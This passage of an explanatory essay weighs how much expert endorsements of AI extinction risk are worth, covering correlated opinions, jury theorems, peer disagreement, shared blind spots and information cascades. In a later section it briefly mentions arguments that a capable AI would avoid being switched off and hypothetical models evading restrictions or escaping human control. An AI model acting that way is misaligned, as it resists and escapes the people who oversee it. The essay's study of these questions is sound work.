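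Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, is closer still to the organiser. He helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his own consulting company, and SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as Palisade's executive director. His opinion may be well informed, but it is the organiser's own and shouldn't count as something the organiser learned by asking others.

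Suppose only one employee in a hundred at these companies thought extinction at least 10% likely. The companies employ thousands of people, so there would still be dozens to interview, many of them on the safety teams where Palisade has contacts. The series would look much the same if half the staff held that view, so it is very weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The ten unpublished interviews would help slightly if the people in them turned out to be calmer or more alarmed than the twelve in the published ones, although Palisade chose them in the same way.

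The interviews show that outsiders are not the only ones who worry about extinction, since some people with inside experience hold these views and will defend them on camera under their own names. But the probability they give may be less informative than it looks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that a 10% estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

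### Signers whom nobody expected

One reply is that some signatures are strong evidence however many people were asked to sign. Suppose a lifelong campaigner on AI risk would sign a new warning with a probability of 98% if the risk were serious and 95% if it weren't. Her signature has a Bayes factor of 1.03. A well-known sceptic might sign with a probability of 10% if the risk were serious and 1% if it weren't. His signature has a Bayes factor of 10, which makes it stronger evidence than the signatures of seventy such campaigners combined.

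American courts rely on similar reasoning. They usually exclude second-hand statements. But if the speaker can't testify, they may admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

An endorsement is also weaker evidence when the signer's past opinions made it predictable. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. He replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to *AI Industry Leaders*, by the campaign group ControlAI. When he signed the extinction statement twelve years later, readers who knew his earlier view had little reason to change their own. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was more informative. He said he had expected AI to surpass people only in 30 to 50 years or more but no longer thought so, and he left Google to be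 free to talk about it. The Next Web reports that he told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% risk of extinction seemed a not unreasonable estimate, but by then people expected him to say something of the kind.

A statement that requires a personal sacrifice shows mainly that the speaker is sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Palisade's twelve, left OpenAI in 2024. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that Kokotajlo rejected a non-disparagement clause and risked millions in equity to speak out. It is hard to believe that he was bluffing, but he could still be mistaken, since people have given up more for false beliefs. His sacrifice in 2024 also doesn't mean that his later statements require one. He now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, so a warning from him in 2026 is part of his job.

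It can also be hard to tell whether a warning serves the speaker's interests or harms them. A laboratory employee who warns about AI may annoy the boss, or may be advertising how powerful the product is. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* raises the suspicion that fear is good marketing and quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, also one of the twelve, who tells viewers to distrust her because the laboratory pays her. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. Such a warning could put off investors, but American companies have to disclose material risks, and naming too many is safer than being sued over one they left out. The lawyers might therefore have included the phrase even if management thought the danger remote.

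Partial quotations can also make someone look like a surprising endorser when they aren't one. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on, has said that "we have to shut the labs down". According to Tom's Hardware, he was describing what should happen if the models prove unsafe, and he dismissed the current fears as a distraction.

Even genuine converts are subject to selection. Suppose there are 1,000 prominent sceptics, each with the probabilities above of changing their mind, 10% if the risk is serious and 1% if it isn't. About 100 will change their minds in the first case and about ten in the second, so a campaign could find ten converts to present in either case. To learn anything from the number of converts, a reader would also need to know how many sceptics had looked at the same evidence and stayed sceptical, and how many worried people had meanwhile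 stopped worrying. A list of signatories doesn't show either number.

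## How many independent opinions a correlated group is worth

Even a reader who knew exactly how many people had declined to sign a letter would need to account for how similar the signers' errors are. Statisticians do this by calculating the group's effective number, which is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information. If the errors of the about 350 people who first signed the 2023 extinction statement had a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their signatures were worth fewer than ten independent opinions.

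### The formula and its ceiling

Suppose n people each estimate how many years it will take AI to automate AI research. Their estimates are right on average, and each person's error has a variance of σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error.

The variance of all n errors added together consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average estimate:

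Var(average) = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of n people is worth n independent opinions if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and one if their errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1). For values of r in between, the number approaches 1/r as the group grows. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out this limit for normally distributed errors in a 1985 paper on information from dependent sources.

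| Correlation r | 30 people | 350 people | 1,400 people | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 350 | 1,400 | none |
| 0.01 | 23 | 78 | 93 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 19 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the opinions of thirty people are worth almost as much as those of 1,400. If individual estimates are typically off by ten years, the average of 350 independent estimates would typically be off by about six months. At a correlation of 0.1, that average would be off by about three years, and at 0.3, by about five and a half.

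You can think of each person's error as a shared part with variance rσ² and a private part with variance (1 − r)σ². The ceiling exists because averaging over a larger group cancels out only the private parts.

A constant bias is worse still, because r doesn't measure it. If people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to enter the field, every estimate from the field might be five years too early. The average of 350 such estimates, or of 350,000, would also be five years too early, even if the rest of their errors were independent.

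The effective number, k, also roughly indicates how far a group's opinion should move a reader. Suppose one person's opinion has a Bayes factor of 2, and 350 people hold that opinion equally strongly. If their errors follow a bell curve, the group's Bayes factor is 2 to the power of k. A reader who starts at 5% ends at about 98% if r is 0.1, but only about 34% if r is 0.3. This calculation is only approximate because signatures are yes-or-no answers rather than estimates, but a modest change in r clearly matters a lot.

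The values 0.1 and 0.3 are assumptions about AI researchers, not measurements. A single survey can't measure r, because r describes how people's errors are correlated, not their opinions. If one researcher expects automated AI research in 2030, another expects it in 2050, and it arrives in 2070, they disagreed by twenty years but were both much too early. Estimating r would require checking many questions with known answers to see whether the same people tend to be wrong together. Even then, the correlation on questions about next year's AI systems might differ from the correlation on extinction.

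### Votes with the same correlation and different accuracy

An endorsement is more like a vote than a numerical estimate. Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, restate his result as a lower limit on the probability that the majority is right:

P(majority correct) ≥ d² / (V + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes. If everyone is equally competent and every pair has the same correlation, the limit depends on the size of the group only through the effective number. For example, if 350 independent voters are each right 80% of the time, the formula guarantees that the majority is right at least 99% of the time. The guarantee falls to 85% if r is 0.1, and to 65% if r is 0.3. Because 65% is below the accuracy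 of one voter, the formula can't rule out that the majority does worse than one voter, though it doesn't show that this happens.

Negative correlations help, because one person's mistake then tends to come with someone else's correct answer. Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme example in which a bare majority of voters is always right, but a different set of people each time. With 101 voters, exactly 51 would be right on every question, so each person would do barely better than a coin toss. It is hard to see how real experts could arrange this, but the example is a reason to value a group whose members make different mistakes.

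Groups with the same competence and the same pairwise correlations can still have very different chances of a correct majority, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) explain in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. Serguei Kaniovski made the same point in 2010 and therefore calculated the best and worst cases that a given competence and correlation allow.

The table shows how large the difference can be. Its middle row is the earlier example of experts who share one body of evidence, and the other rows vary that example. In every row, each person is right 60% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two votes is 1/6, so the effective number can never exceed six.

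| Competence when the evidence is good | Competence when it misleads | How often it misleads | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 50% of the time | 50% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% of the time | 80% |
| 67% | 0% | 10% of the time | 90% |

The majority of a very large group is wrong whenever the evidence pushes each member's chance of being right below one half, however far below. Evidence that misleads people often but slightly can produce the same correlation as evidence that misleads them rarely but completely, yet the majority is much more likely to be right in the second case. So even if someone measured r precisely among AI researchers, readers would still need to know how often the evidence in this field misleads people.

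### Correlation from leaders and networks

Nobody sees a correlation directly, but it may be possible to guess how often people copy a prominent colleague. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to turn one into the other. He uses the simple model of deference from the discussion of jury theorems, with c as the probability that a person copies the leader. If the leader is exactly as competent as the followers, then

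r = c²

The correlation is the square of the copying rate because two people share the leader's mistake only if both copied. If each person copies 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.01, so 350 people are still worth 78 independent opinions. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to copying about 32% of the time, and 0.3 to about 55%.

The relationship changes if the leader is right more often than the followers. Suppose followers would be right 60% of the time alone, but on half of all questions they copy a leader who is right 80% of the time. Karge's formula for unequal competence then gives a correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.25. A leader who was never wrong would create no correlation once the truth is given, because there would be no mistakes to share.

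In this model, if people copy their leader more often than a certain limit, the majority of a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong. Karge converts that limit on copying into a limit on r, which is 1/36, or about 0.028, when the leader and the followers are each right 60% of the time. An r of 0.1 is above this limit, so the majority is right 60% of the time, exactly as often as the leader alone. The effective number is close to ten, but the majority of eleven independent people with the same competence would be right 75% of the time, so the effective number overstates how reliable this group is.

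Braha and de Aguiar model voters who influence one another as well as following leaders. The voters start with no information of their own. A few leaders never change their minds, and everyone else repeatedly picks another person and either copies that person's view or, with some probability, adopts the opposite one.

If three of the five leaders are right and voters always copy, each voter ends up right 60% of the time, and any two votes have a correlation of 1/6. The groups in the table above have the same figures, but here the majority of a very large electorate is right 69% of the time. If the voters had listened only to the leaders, their votes would have been independent and the majority would almost certainly have been right. Braha and de Aguiar prove more generally that conversation between voters lowers the majority's accuracy in this model, provided that the correct side has more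 influence among the leaders and voters copy more often than they oppose.

They also simulated 501 voters with an average of about eight contacts each, and varied who was connected to whom. When a few people had far more contacts than the rest, votes were more strongly correlated and the majority was right less often than in a random network. People with many contacts act as secondary opinion leaders, because others are more likely to meet and copy them. When the voters formed a ring and were connected only to their nearest neighbours, correlations were weaker and the majority was right more often.

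A research field in which most people follow the same few prominent scientists would resemble the network with a few well-connected people. But AI researchers also run experiments and examine one another's arguments. The model deliberately leaves out both activities, so it shows only the effect of copying.

The same model shows that a group can have a high effective number and still be unreliable. If voters do the opposite of what they hear even 1% of the time, correlations shrink towards zero as the electorate grows, and the effective number rises without limit. But each voter's chance of being right also sinks towards 50%, and so does the majority's, so the votes carry almost no information about the question.

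### Three hundred people in three groups

Using a single value of r assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated, but real signatories come in clusters, such as colleagues, former students of the same professor, or readers of the same blog. Suppose one letter is signed by 300 people from three tight groups of 100, and another by 30 people who each belong to a different group. The correlation within a group is 0.9, and people in different groups are independent.

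Each group of 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent opinions. The 300 signers are therefore worth about 3.3 independent opinions, while the 30 signers of the shorter letter are worth 30, about nine times as many.

Few groups are that uniform, but the shorter letter still represents more independent opinions when the groups are much less uniform. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the 300 people are worth about 5.9 independent opinions. The correlation has to fall to about 0.09 before they match the 30. The comparison is also fairly robust if the groups are not quite independent. With a correlation of 0.9 within groups and 0.02 between people in different groups, the 30 signers are worth about 19 independent opinions and the 300 about 3.2.

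If the three tight groups were otherwise independent, recruiting another hundred people from one of them would add less than 0.001 to the effective number of opinions. One person from a fourth independent group would add 1, provided that the reader weights groups by how much independent information they provide instead of counting every name equally. A campaign that wanted to inform readers would therefore look for people unlike those who had already signed, since asking signers to bring their colleagues would mostly just make the list longer.

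It is hard to decide which signers belong in the same group. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a small number of companies, but counting companies instead of people would give too little weight to two colleagues who had studied different systems and too much to two researchers at rival companies who had formed their views from the same essay. Grouping the signers correctly requires knowing where their opinions came from, which a list of names and employers only partly shows.

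### Do people notice when opinions overlap?

Readers can correct for a shared source only if they notice it and realise that it matters. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this correction, using 188 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more money for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. Half of the participants saw these four estimates. The other half saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

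Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can recover the others. B's estimate, for example, is twice the average of A and B, minus A. In one task, the true number was 10,000 and the computers' estimates were 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708. The best estimate from these is their average, about 7,232, which was also the median answer of the people who saw them directly. The people who saw A's estimate averaged into each of the other three had a median answer of 6,200. If they had just averaged the four numbers they saw, they would have answered about 4,888.

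The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten tasks, always in the direction that double-counting A would produce. Most participants either corrected for the repetition almost fully or ignored it almost completely. Tripling the payments led participants to spend longer on the tasks but didn't reduce the error.

The size of the error varied widely with the set-up. Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix gives the median score for each version, on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the main version but 0.24 in a repeat with no time limit on the instructions. With two computers and one average it was 0. With two computers and three averages it rose to 0.25, although the mathematics was no harder. When the same people worked with both kinds of information, and so had a reason to think about the difference, the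 vast majority answered correctly. The participants could evidently do the arithmetic, but many didn't see that it was needed. Unlike readers of an open letter, they also knew exactly how their four numbers were connected.

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read fictional news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, plus one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

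| Experiment | Increase with four separate sources | Increase with one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with questions about the sources first | 14 points | 11 points |

The increases are relative to people who read one article on each side. Repeating one source raised confidence almost as much as citing four, and people could usually identify which sources they had read. Because readers might reasonably trust an expert whom four journalists had chosen separately, Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check their sources. The result hardly changed. In a fourth experiment, the illusion persisted even when participants had just said that independent sources were more believable.

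None of the differences between four sources and one was statistically significant, but with 80 people per group the experiments could easily have missed a small one. Separate sources came out slightly ahead each time, by 2, 1 and 3 points. People may therefore discount repetition a little, though by far less than the 12 to 15 points they should if only original sources count. They did discount it properly for claims about things a witness could see directly, such as an event, but whether AI could escape human control is not that kind of claim.

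Later work suggests that apparent agreement also persuades people about real claims, not just invented articles. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims in mock social-media posts, and almost all of them moved towards the consensus. But people can learn to recognise when apparent agreement comes from one repeated source. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* reports that Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, and her team retested the illusion and found a way to prevent it.

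## Agreement among people who know the same arguments

People who worry about AI risk have often read the same books and reports, or learned the arguments from someone who had. A reader can examine these arguments for herself, whereas with a rumour she could do little more than ask where each person had heard it. How much other people's acceptance of an argument should still matter to her depends on how well she has examined it and on whether they would have noticed a flaw in it.

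### When evidence makes an opinion redundant

A detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene because they suggest that the suspect was there. If she already knows that he was there when the crime happened, the fingerprints tell her nothing more about his guilt. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, uses this example to explain screening off, an idea he takes from Reichenbach. Let A be the claim that the suspect is guilty, B the fingerprints, and C his presence at the scene. C screens off B from A if two conditions hold:

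P(A | B) > P(A)

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

The first condition means that B is evidence for A when B is all you know. The second means that once you know C, learning B doesn't change the probability of A.

Suppose two people hear that an expert accepts an argument that AI will escape human control. One has never read the argument, so the expert's opinion is evidence that a good argument exists. The other has worked through it and knows exactly how strongly it supports its conclusion. For him, the argument screens off the opinion, meaning that the opinion gives him no further evidence for the conclusion.

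Few readers know exactly how strong an argument is, so most are somewhere between these two. Someone who read the argument but couldn't follow it is hardly better able to judge it than someone who never read it.

Weatherson asks how many pieces of evidence a rational person has after she judges a claim on the basis of some evidence. She might have two, the original evidence and the fact that she, a sensible person, reached that verdict. The evidence might instead screen off the verdict, meaning that the verdict adds no further support. Or the verdict might screen off the evidence, so that she may rely only on the fact that someone like her reached this conclusion. Weatherson argues against this last view, which he calls "Judgments Screen Evidence".

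One of Weatherson's objections is that this leads to a regress. If a person's first judgment replaces her evidence, she can form a second judgment based on the first, the second then replaces the first, and so on until she has no evidence left. He also imagines two people who know that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and nothing else. One says there are four pieces of fruit and the other, equally confident, says five. He thinks the first should stay at four, because that plainly follows from what she knows.

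These objections support the view that a reader may keep relying on an argument after she has judged it, but they don't show that she may ignore other people's judgments of it. Weatherson describes the view that evidence screens off judgments but doesn't defend it, and when he discusses disagreement he counts a judgment as further evidence.

### Other people's verdicts as a check on your own

The main reason to listen to others after studying an argument is that you may have misjudged it. Weatherson discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor prescribes a treatment and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms haven't changed, but Christensen thinks the doctor should now be less confident in his prescription. Weatherson agrees that the doctor should have the prescription checked, but only because doctors have a duty to be careful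 before they act. He thinks the doctor should still believe what the symptoms support.

Adam Elga's Equal Weight View goes further than Christensen's example requires. On this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking about the question, of being right in such a disagreement. If you would have said that you were both equally likely to be right, your confidence should now be 50%. Elga rules out using your own reasoning about the disputed question as grounds for thinking less of your adviser.

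Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, explains the appeal of giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, then rejects that view. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a close race and see different horses win, it seems obvious that both should suspend judgment. The same goes for two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. On that view, people with different degrees of belief should meet in the middle, so an agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% probability and an atheist who gives it 10% should both move to 30%.

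With an argument, unlike a thermometer reading, you can inspect the steps that led to the conclusion. When Weatherson counts the evidence in a dispute between two equally reliable people, their judgments cancel out, but the evidence they both judged remains and may favour one side. Kelly calls his own alternative the Total Evidence View because it counts the original evidence as well as the opinions.

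Kelly also doubts that every difference of opinion means someone has made a mistake. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 70% probability, and someone with the same evidence gives it slightly less. Each of you thinks the other's figure is reasonable. The Equal Weight View still requires both of you to move toward the other's figure, and Kelly finds that requirement hard to believe. A defender can reply that any body of evidence justifies exactly one level of confidence, so at least one of you has misjudged it. That seems too strict for a question like AI risk, where nobody could say why the evidence supports 7% and rules out 8%.

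Even if Elga is wrong about how far to move, a reader who might have missed a flaw should give some weight to people who looked for one. If she has found no flaw herself, their agreement helps her only if they would have caught flaws that she would miss. A mathematician who has checked a short proof learns little when ten first-year students approve it, but she might learn a lot from the approval of one colleague who works in a different branch of the subject.

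### Jurors who have all seen the same evidence

In court, all jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, represent this with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Their arrows run from the defendant's guilt or innocence to the evidence, and from the evidence to each juror's vote, whereas Condorcet's jury theorem requires arrows straight from guilt or innocence to the votes. They think their network describes many expert panels and arguably every courtroom.

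The difference matters because the jurors can learn about the crime only through the evidence. If you knew exactly what the evidence supported, you would learn nothing more from their votes about whether the defendant did it. A larger jury becomes almost certain to settle on the best interpretation of the evidence, but that interpretation can be wrong, as when an honest witness has confused the defendant with his brother. The majority's accuracy therefore has a ceiling, which Dietrich and List prove is the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The same ceiling applied to the experts who shared evidence in the earlier example.

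They also prove that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror has an 80% chance of interpreting it correctly. Someone who wasn't in court and hears that one juror voted to convict should give guilt a 74% probability. If three jurors vote and all of them convict, the probability rises to 89%. With twelve or even a thousand, it is 90%. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 95%, no number of jurors can reach it.

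A judge who sat through the trial and interpreted the evidence perfectly would have been 90% confident before anyone voted. The jury's votes save the outsider from going through the evidence herself, but they can't justify more confidence than the judge already had.

The model no longer fits exactly if jurors bring knowledge of their own. A juror who is a locksmith may notice that the door in the photographs couldn't have been forced. In *DESACORDO E DEFERÊNCIA A ESPECIALISTAS*, Alves and Posselt describe a similar case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Two experts separately read a new book in their field, and both accept a claim because of it. A novice has more reason to believe the claim after hearing from both experts than after hearing from one, because each also used her own training to judge the book.

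### Followers who could have disagreed

Philosophers disagree about whether a novice should judge a dispute between experts by counting how many are on each side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that counting is often a mistake and gives the example of a follower who believes whatever his leader believes. The follower's agreement adds no evidence once you know the leader's view. The same is true of someone who signs a letter only because the first person did. Kelly, quoted by Alves and Posselt, similarly argues that the intellectual case for a religion would be no stronger if its followers had had twice as many children.

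In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies the general principle that an opinion adds nothing unless it is independent. Lackey argues that even a completely dependent opinion can count if the follower has used some judgment, for example by checking whether the leader is trustworthy. A follower's agreement is some evidence if they could have dissented.

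Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one. All three are usually reliable, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. If he copied blindly, you effectively have one answer against one. Barnett explains that if you could have been certain, before seeing Chad's answer, that he would agree with Beth, his answer adds no evidence to hers.

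Suppose Beth is right five times out of six (about 83%). If Chad copies her blindly, the answer they share is also 83% likely to be right. If he checks her work and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake, an answer he keeps is 91% likely to be right. If he had worked the problem out alone, with the same accuracy and with errors independent of hers, an answer they agreed on would be 96% likely to be right. Lackey is therefore right that someone who copies can add information, though less than someone who works alone.

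She also describes a follower who checks the person he copies but not her answer. If Chad investigated Beth's record before copying her, his agreement suggests that he found it good. Barnett replies that the useful information is Chad's verdict on Beth's record. If you already knew that verdict, it would make no difference whether Chad copied her answer or missed the exam.

Two people can be completely dependent in Barnett's sense without having met. In his example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say the chicken is male. One woman uses an equally reliable rule based on head movements and says it is female. The chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because everyone who uses the strut rule on it will get the same answer. People who apply the same standard argument to AI could be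 in a similar position, even if each worked through it alone.

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if, given the opinions you already know, the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. It isn't enough that the follower might have disagreed. In another of Barnett's examples, Anna and Beth are each right 90% of the time, and Chad tosses a coin to decide which of them to copy. Chad is also right 90% of the time, and you can't predict his answer when Anna and Beth differ. But if you already know both of their answers, his adds no evidence about the claim, because his choice between them depends only on the coin. Lackey's careful copier can meet the condition, but Goldman's follower doesn't.

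Agreement is stronger evidence when people's errors are negatively correlated than when their errors are independent. Barnett gives the example of two people with complementary skills, who seldom agree on a wrong answer. If a computer scientist and a historian of technology both accept a claim about how companies will use AI, the claim may be more likely to be true than if two equally reliable computer scientists had accepted it.

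The same test works when one person persuades another. If Beth offers an argument and Chad accepts it, Barnett asks how likely Chad was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted either, his agreement adds no evidence beyond hers.

### Ten reviewers and a flaw they would all miss

Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Reviewers always approve a sound argument. If the argument is flawed, each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching the flaw and otherwise approves by mistake. One approval is certain if the argument is sound and 60% likely if it isn't, which gives a Bayes factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

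If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, ten of them would all miss a flaw with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The probability that the argument is sound after ten approvals is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.006) ≈ 0.99

Now suppose that 30% of flawed arguments have a flaw that every reviewer would miss. Perhaps they all learned the subject from the same textbook, and the flaw is an assumption that the textbook never questions. For each reviewer to catch 40% of flaws overall, as before, he must catch about 57% of the others. The chance that ten reviewers all approve a flawed argument is now slightly over 30%, almost all of it from flaws that none of them could see. Their approval gives

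0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.59

| Approvals | Probability that the argument is sound, if mistakes are independent | Probability that it is sound, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 54% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 55% |
| 5 | 85% | 58% |
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 59% |

Each reviewer catches 40% of flaws either way, so looking at a single reviewer would not reveal the difference. After five approvals, the shared blind spot accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt, and going from ten approvals to a hundred raises the probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The limit depends heavily on how common such blind spots are. It would be 81% if the rate were 10%, and 98% if the rate were 1%. Nobody has measured this rate for arguments about AI risk, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence from a large number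 of approvals is.

One reviewer with a different background can provide more evidence than ninety similar ones. If she also catches 40% of flaws, and is as likely to catch a flaw the first ten would miss as any other flaw, her approval raises the probability that the argument is sound from 59% to 70%. A reader who could catch 90% of flaws of every kind would do better to check the argument herself. If she found nothing wrong, her probability would rise from 30% to 81%.

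An objection from a single reviewer can outweigh all the approvals. In the example, reviewers never reject a sound argument, so one rejection proves a flaw. Real reviewers do raise mistaken objections, so the reader has to judge whether the objection is right, which she can do by examining the disputed step. If the flaw is real, it doesn't matter that a hundred people overlooked it.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the reader thinks the conclusion has a 10% chance of being true even when the argument fails, then after ten approvals from people with the shared blind spot, she will be about 63% confident in the conclusion and 59% confident in the argument.

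### Published arguments and private evidence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known published argument for AI risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that a wide range of goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed a related argument in a 2021 report. He divided it into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe before 2070. He later raised his estimate to over 10%.

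People whose concern rests on works like these are like the ten reviewers, provided they checked the argument. Their agreement is useful to someone who has never read Bostrom or Carlsmith, because it suggests that the arguments have no obvious flaw. It is less useful to someone who has studied both closely, and helps mainly if the endorsers know things that this reader doesn't. Neither reader should keep raising their estimate as the list grows, because the later signers read the same works as the earlier ones.

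Bostrom's early readers might have shared a blind spot. In 2014 nobody could test his argument on large language models, which learn mostly from human writing. If most readers pictured a machine with one fixed goal, they might not have noticed if part of the argument failed for other kinds of systems. This possibility is a reason to value the opinion of someone who examined the argument after working with large language models, whether that person accepts or rejects it. It doesn't show that any part of the argument does fail.

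Carlsmith divides the argument into separate premises, which makes it easier to see what an endorser has checked. An AI engineer may be well placed to judge whether highly capable systems are feasible, and an economist to judge whether companies would have strong incentives to deploy them. Both may know little about whether people could regain control after something went wrong. If all the endorsers checked only the premises in their own fields, and none of those fields covered regaining control, hundreds of experts could endorse the argument without any of them having examined that premise.

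Company staff may have evidence that hasn't been published. An employee who has watched an unreleased model evade its restrictions knows something that a reader of Bostrom doesn't, so her opinion is evidence even to someone who already knows the published arguments. If she can't disclose what she saw, her opinion may be the only sign of it that outsiders get. Agreement among a hundred colleagues who saw the same test would mainly show that they had interpreted it correctly. An employee of another company who had seen a different model do something similar would add new evidence.

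People with access to private evidence may still base their endorsements on public arguments. Some joined AI companies because published arguments had already convinced them that the technology was dangerous. Suppose such an employee has a 90% chance of signing a warning if the company's internal tests are alarming, and an 80% chance if they are reassuring. Her signature has a Bayes factor of about 1.1 in favour of alarming tests. A colleague who arrived with no interest in the subject might have a 30% chance of signing if the tests are alarming and a 5% chance if they are reassuring, which gives a factor of 6. Both saw the same results, but outsiders can learn much more about them from the colleague's signature.

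Outsiders can better judge which kind of endorser an employee is if she says what changed her mind and when.

Once a company publishes its private evidence, insiders are no longer the only people who can assess it. The evaluations that Dawn Song cited when she signed *Pacing the Frontier* are already public. Security researchers who can assess those results themselves need Song's opinion only as a check on their own reading. Other readers still have to rely on someone with that expertise.

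Evidence from inside a company may also concern only part of the argument. Suppose a reader thinks a catastrophe requires that future models try to escape human control and that people fail to stop them. She gives the first a 50% probability, and the second 50% if the first happens, so the combined probability is 25%. Reports from staff at several companies then convince her that the first is 90% likely, which raises the combined probability to 45%. Even if more reports made her certain of the first, the combined probability would rise only to 50% unless her second estimate also changed. The reports may give her little reason to change it, because a model's attempt to escape in a laboratory may be weak evidence of whether people could stop a more capable one outside it.

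## Information cascades: following those who spoke first

Someone who can't check an argument herself, and has only a hint of whether it is right, may sensibly look at what others have decided. If people decide one after another, the first few choices can settle what everyone else does. Economists call this an information cascade. People in a cascade rationally follow earlier choices whatever their own information suggests, so their choices give others no new information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the best-known model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year.

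### The model, one person at a time

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide in turn whether to endorse or reject it. They care only about being right. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees and that points to the right answer two times in three. The signals are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. Each person can also see all the earlier choices.

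Ann decides first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. If she endorses the claim, everyone after her knows her signal favoured it.

Bob goes second. If his signal also favours the claim, he endorses it. If his signal is against the claim, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Carol sees two endorsements. Ann's signal certainly favoured the claim and Bob's probably did, though he may have tossed a coin. The chance of two endorsements is 5/9 if the claim is true and 2/9 if it is false, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.5. If Carol's own signal is against the claim, with a Bayes factor of 1/2, the odds are still 1.25 to 1 in favour, so she endorses the claim anyway.

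Dan can work out that Carol would have endorsed the claim whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. That leaves him with Ann's choice, Bob's choice and one signal of his own, which is what Carol had. He endorses the claim too, and so does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals must have been opposite, so they cancel out. Carol is then in the same position Ann was in. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one side leads by two.

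| People who have chosen | Cascade on the right answer | No cascade yet | Cascade on the wrong answer |
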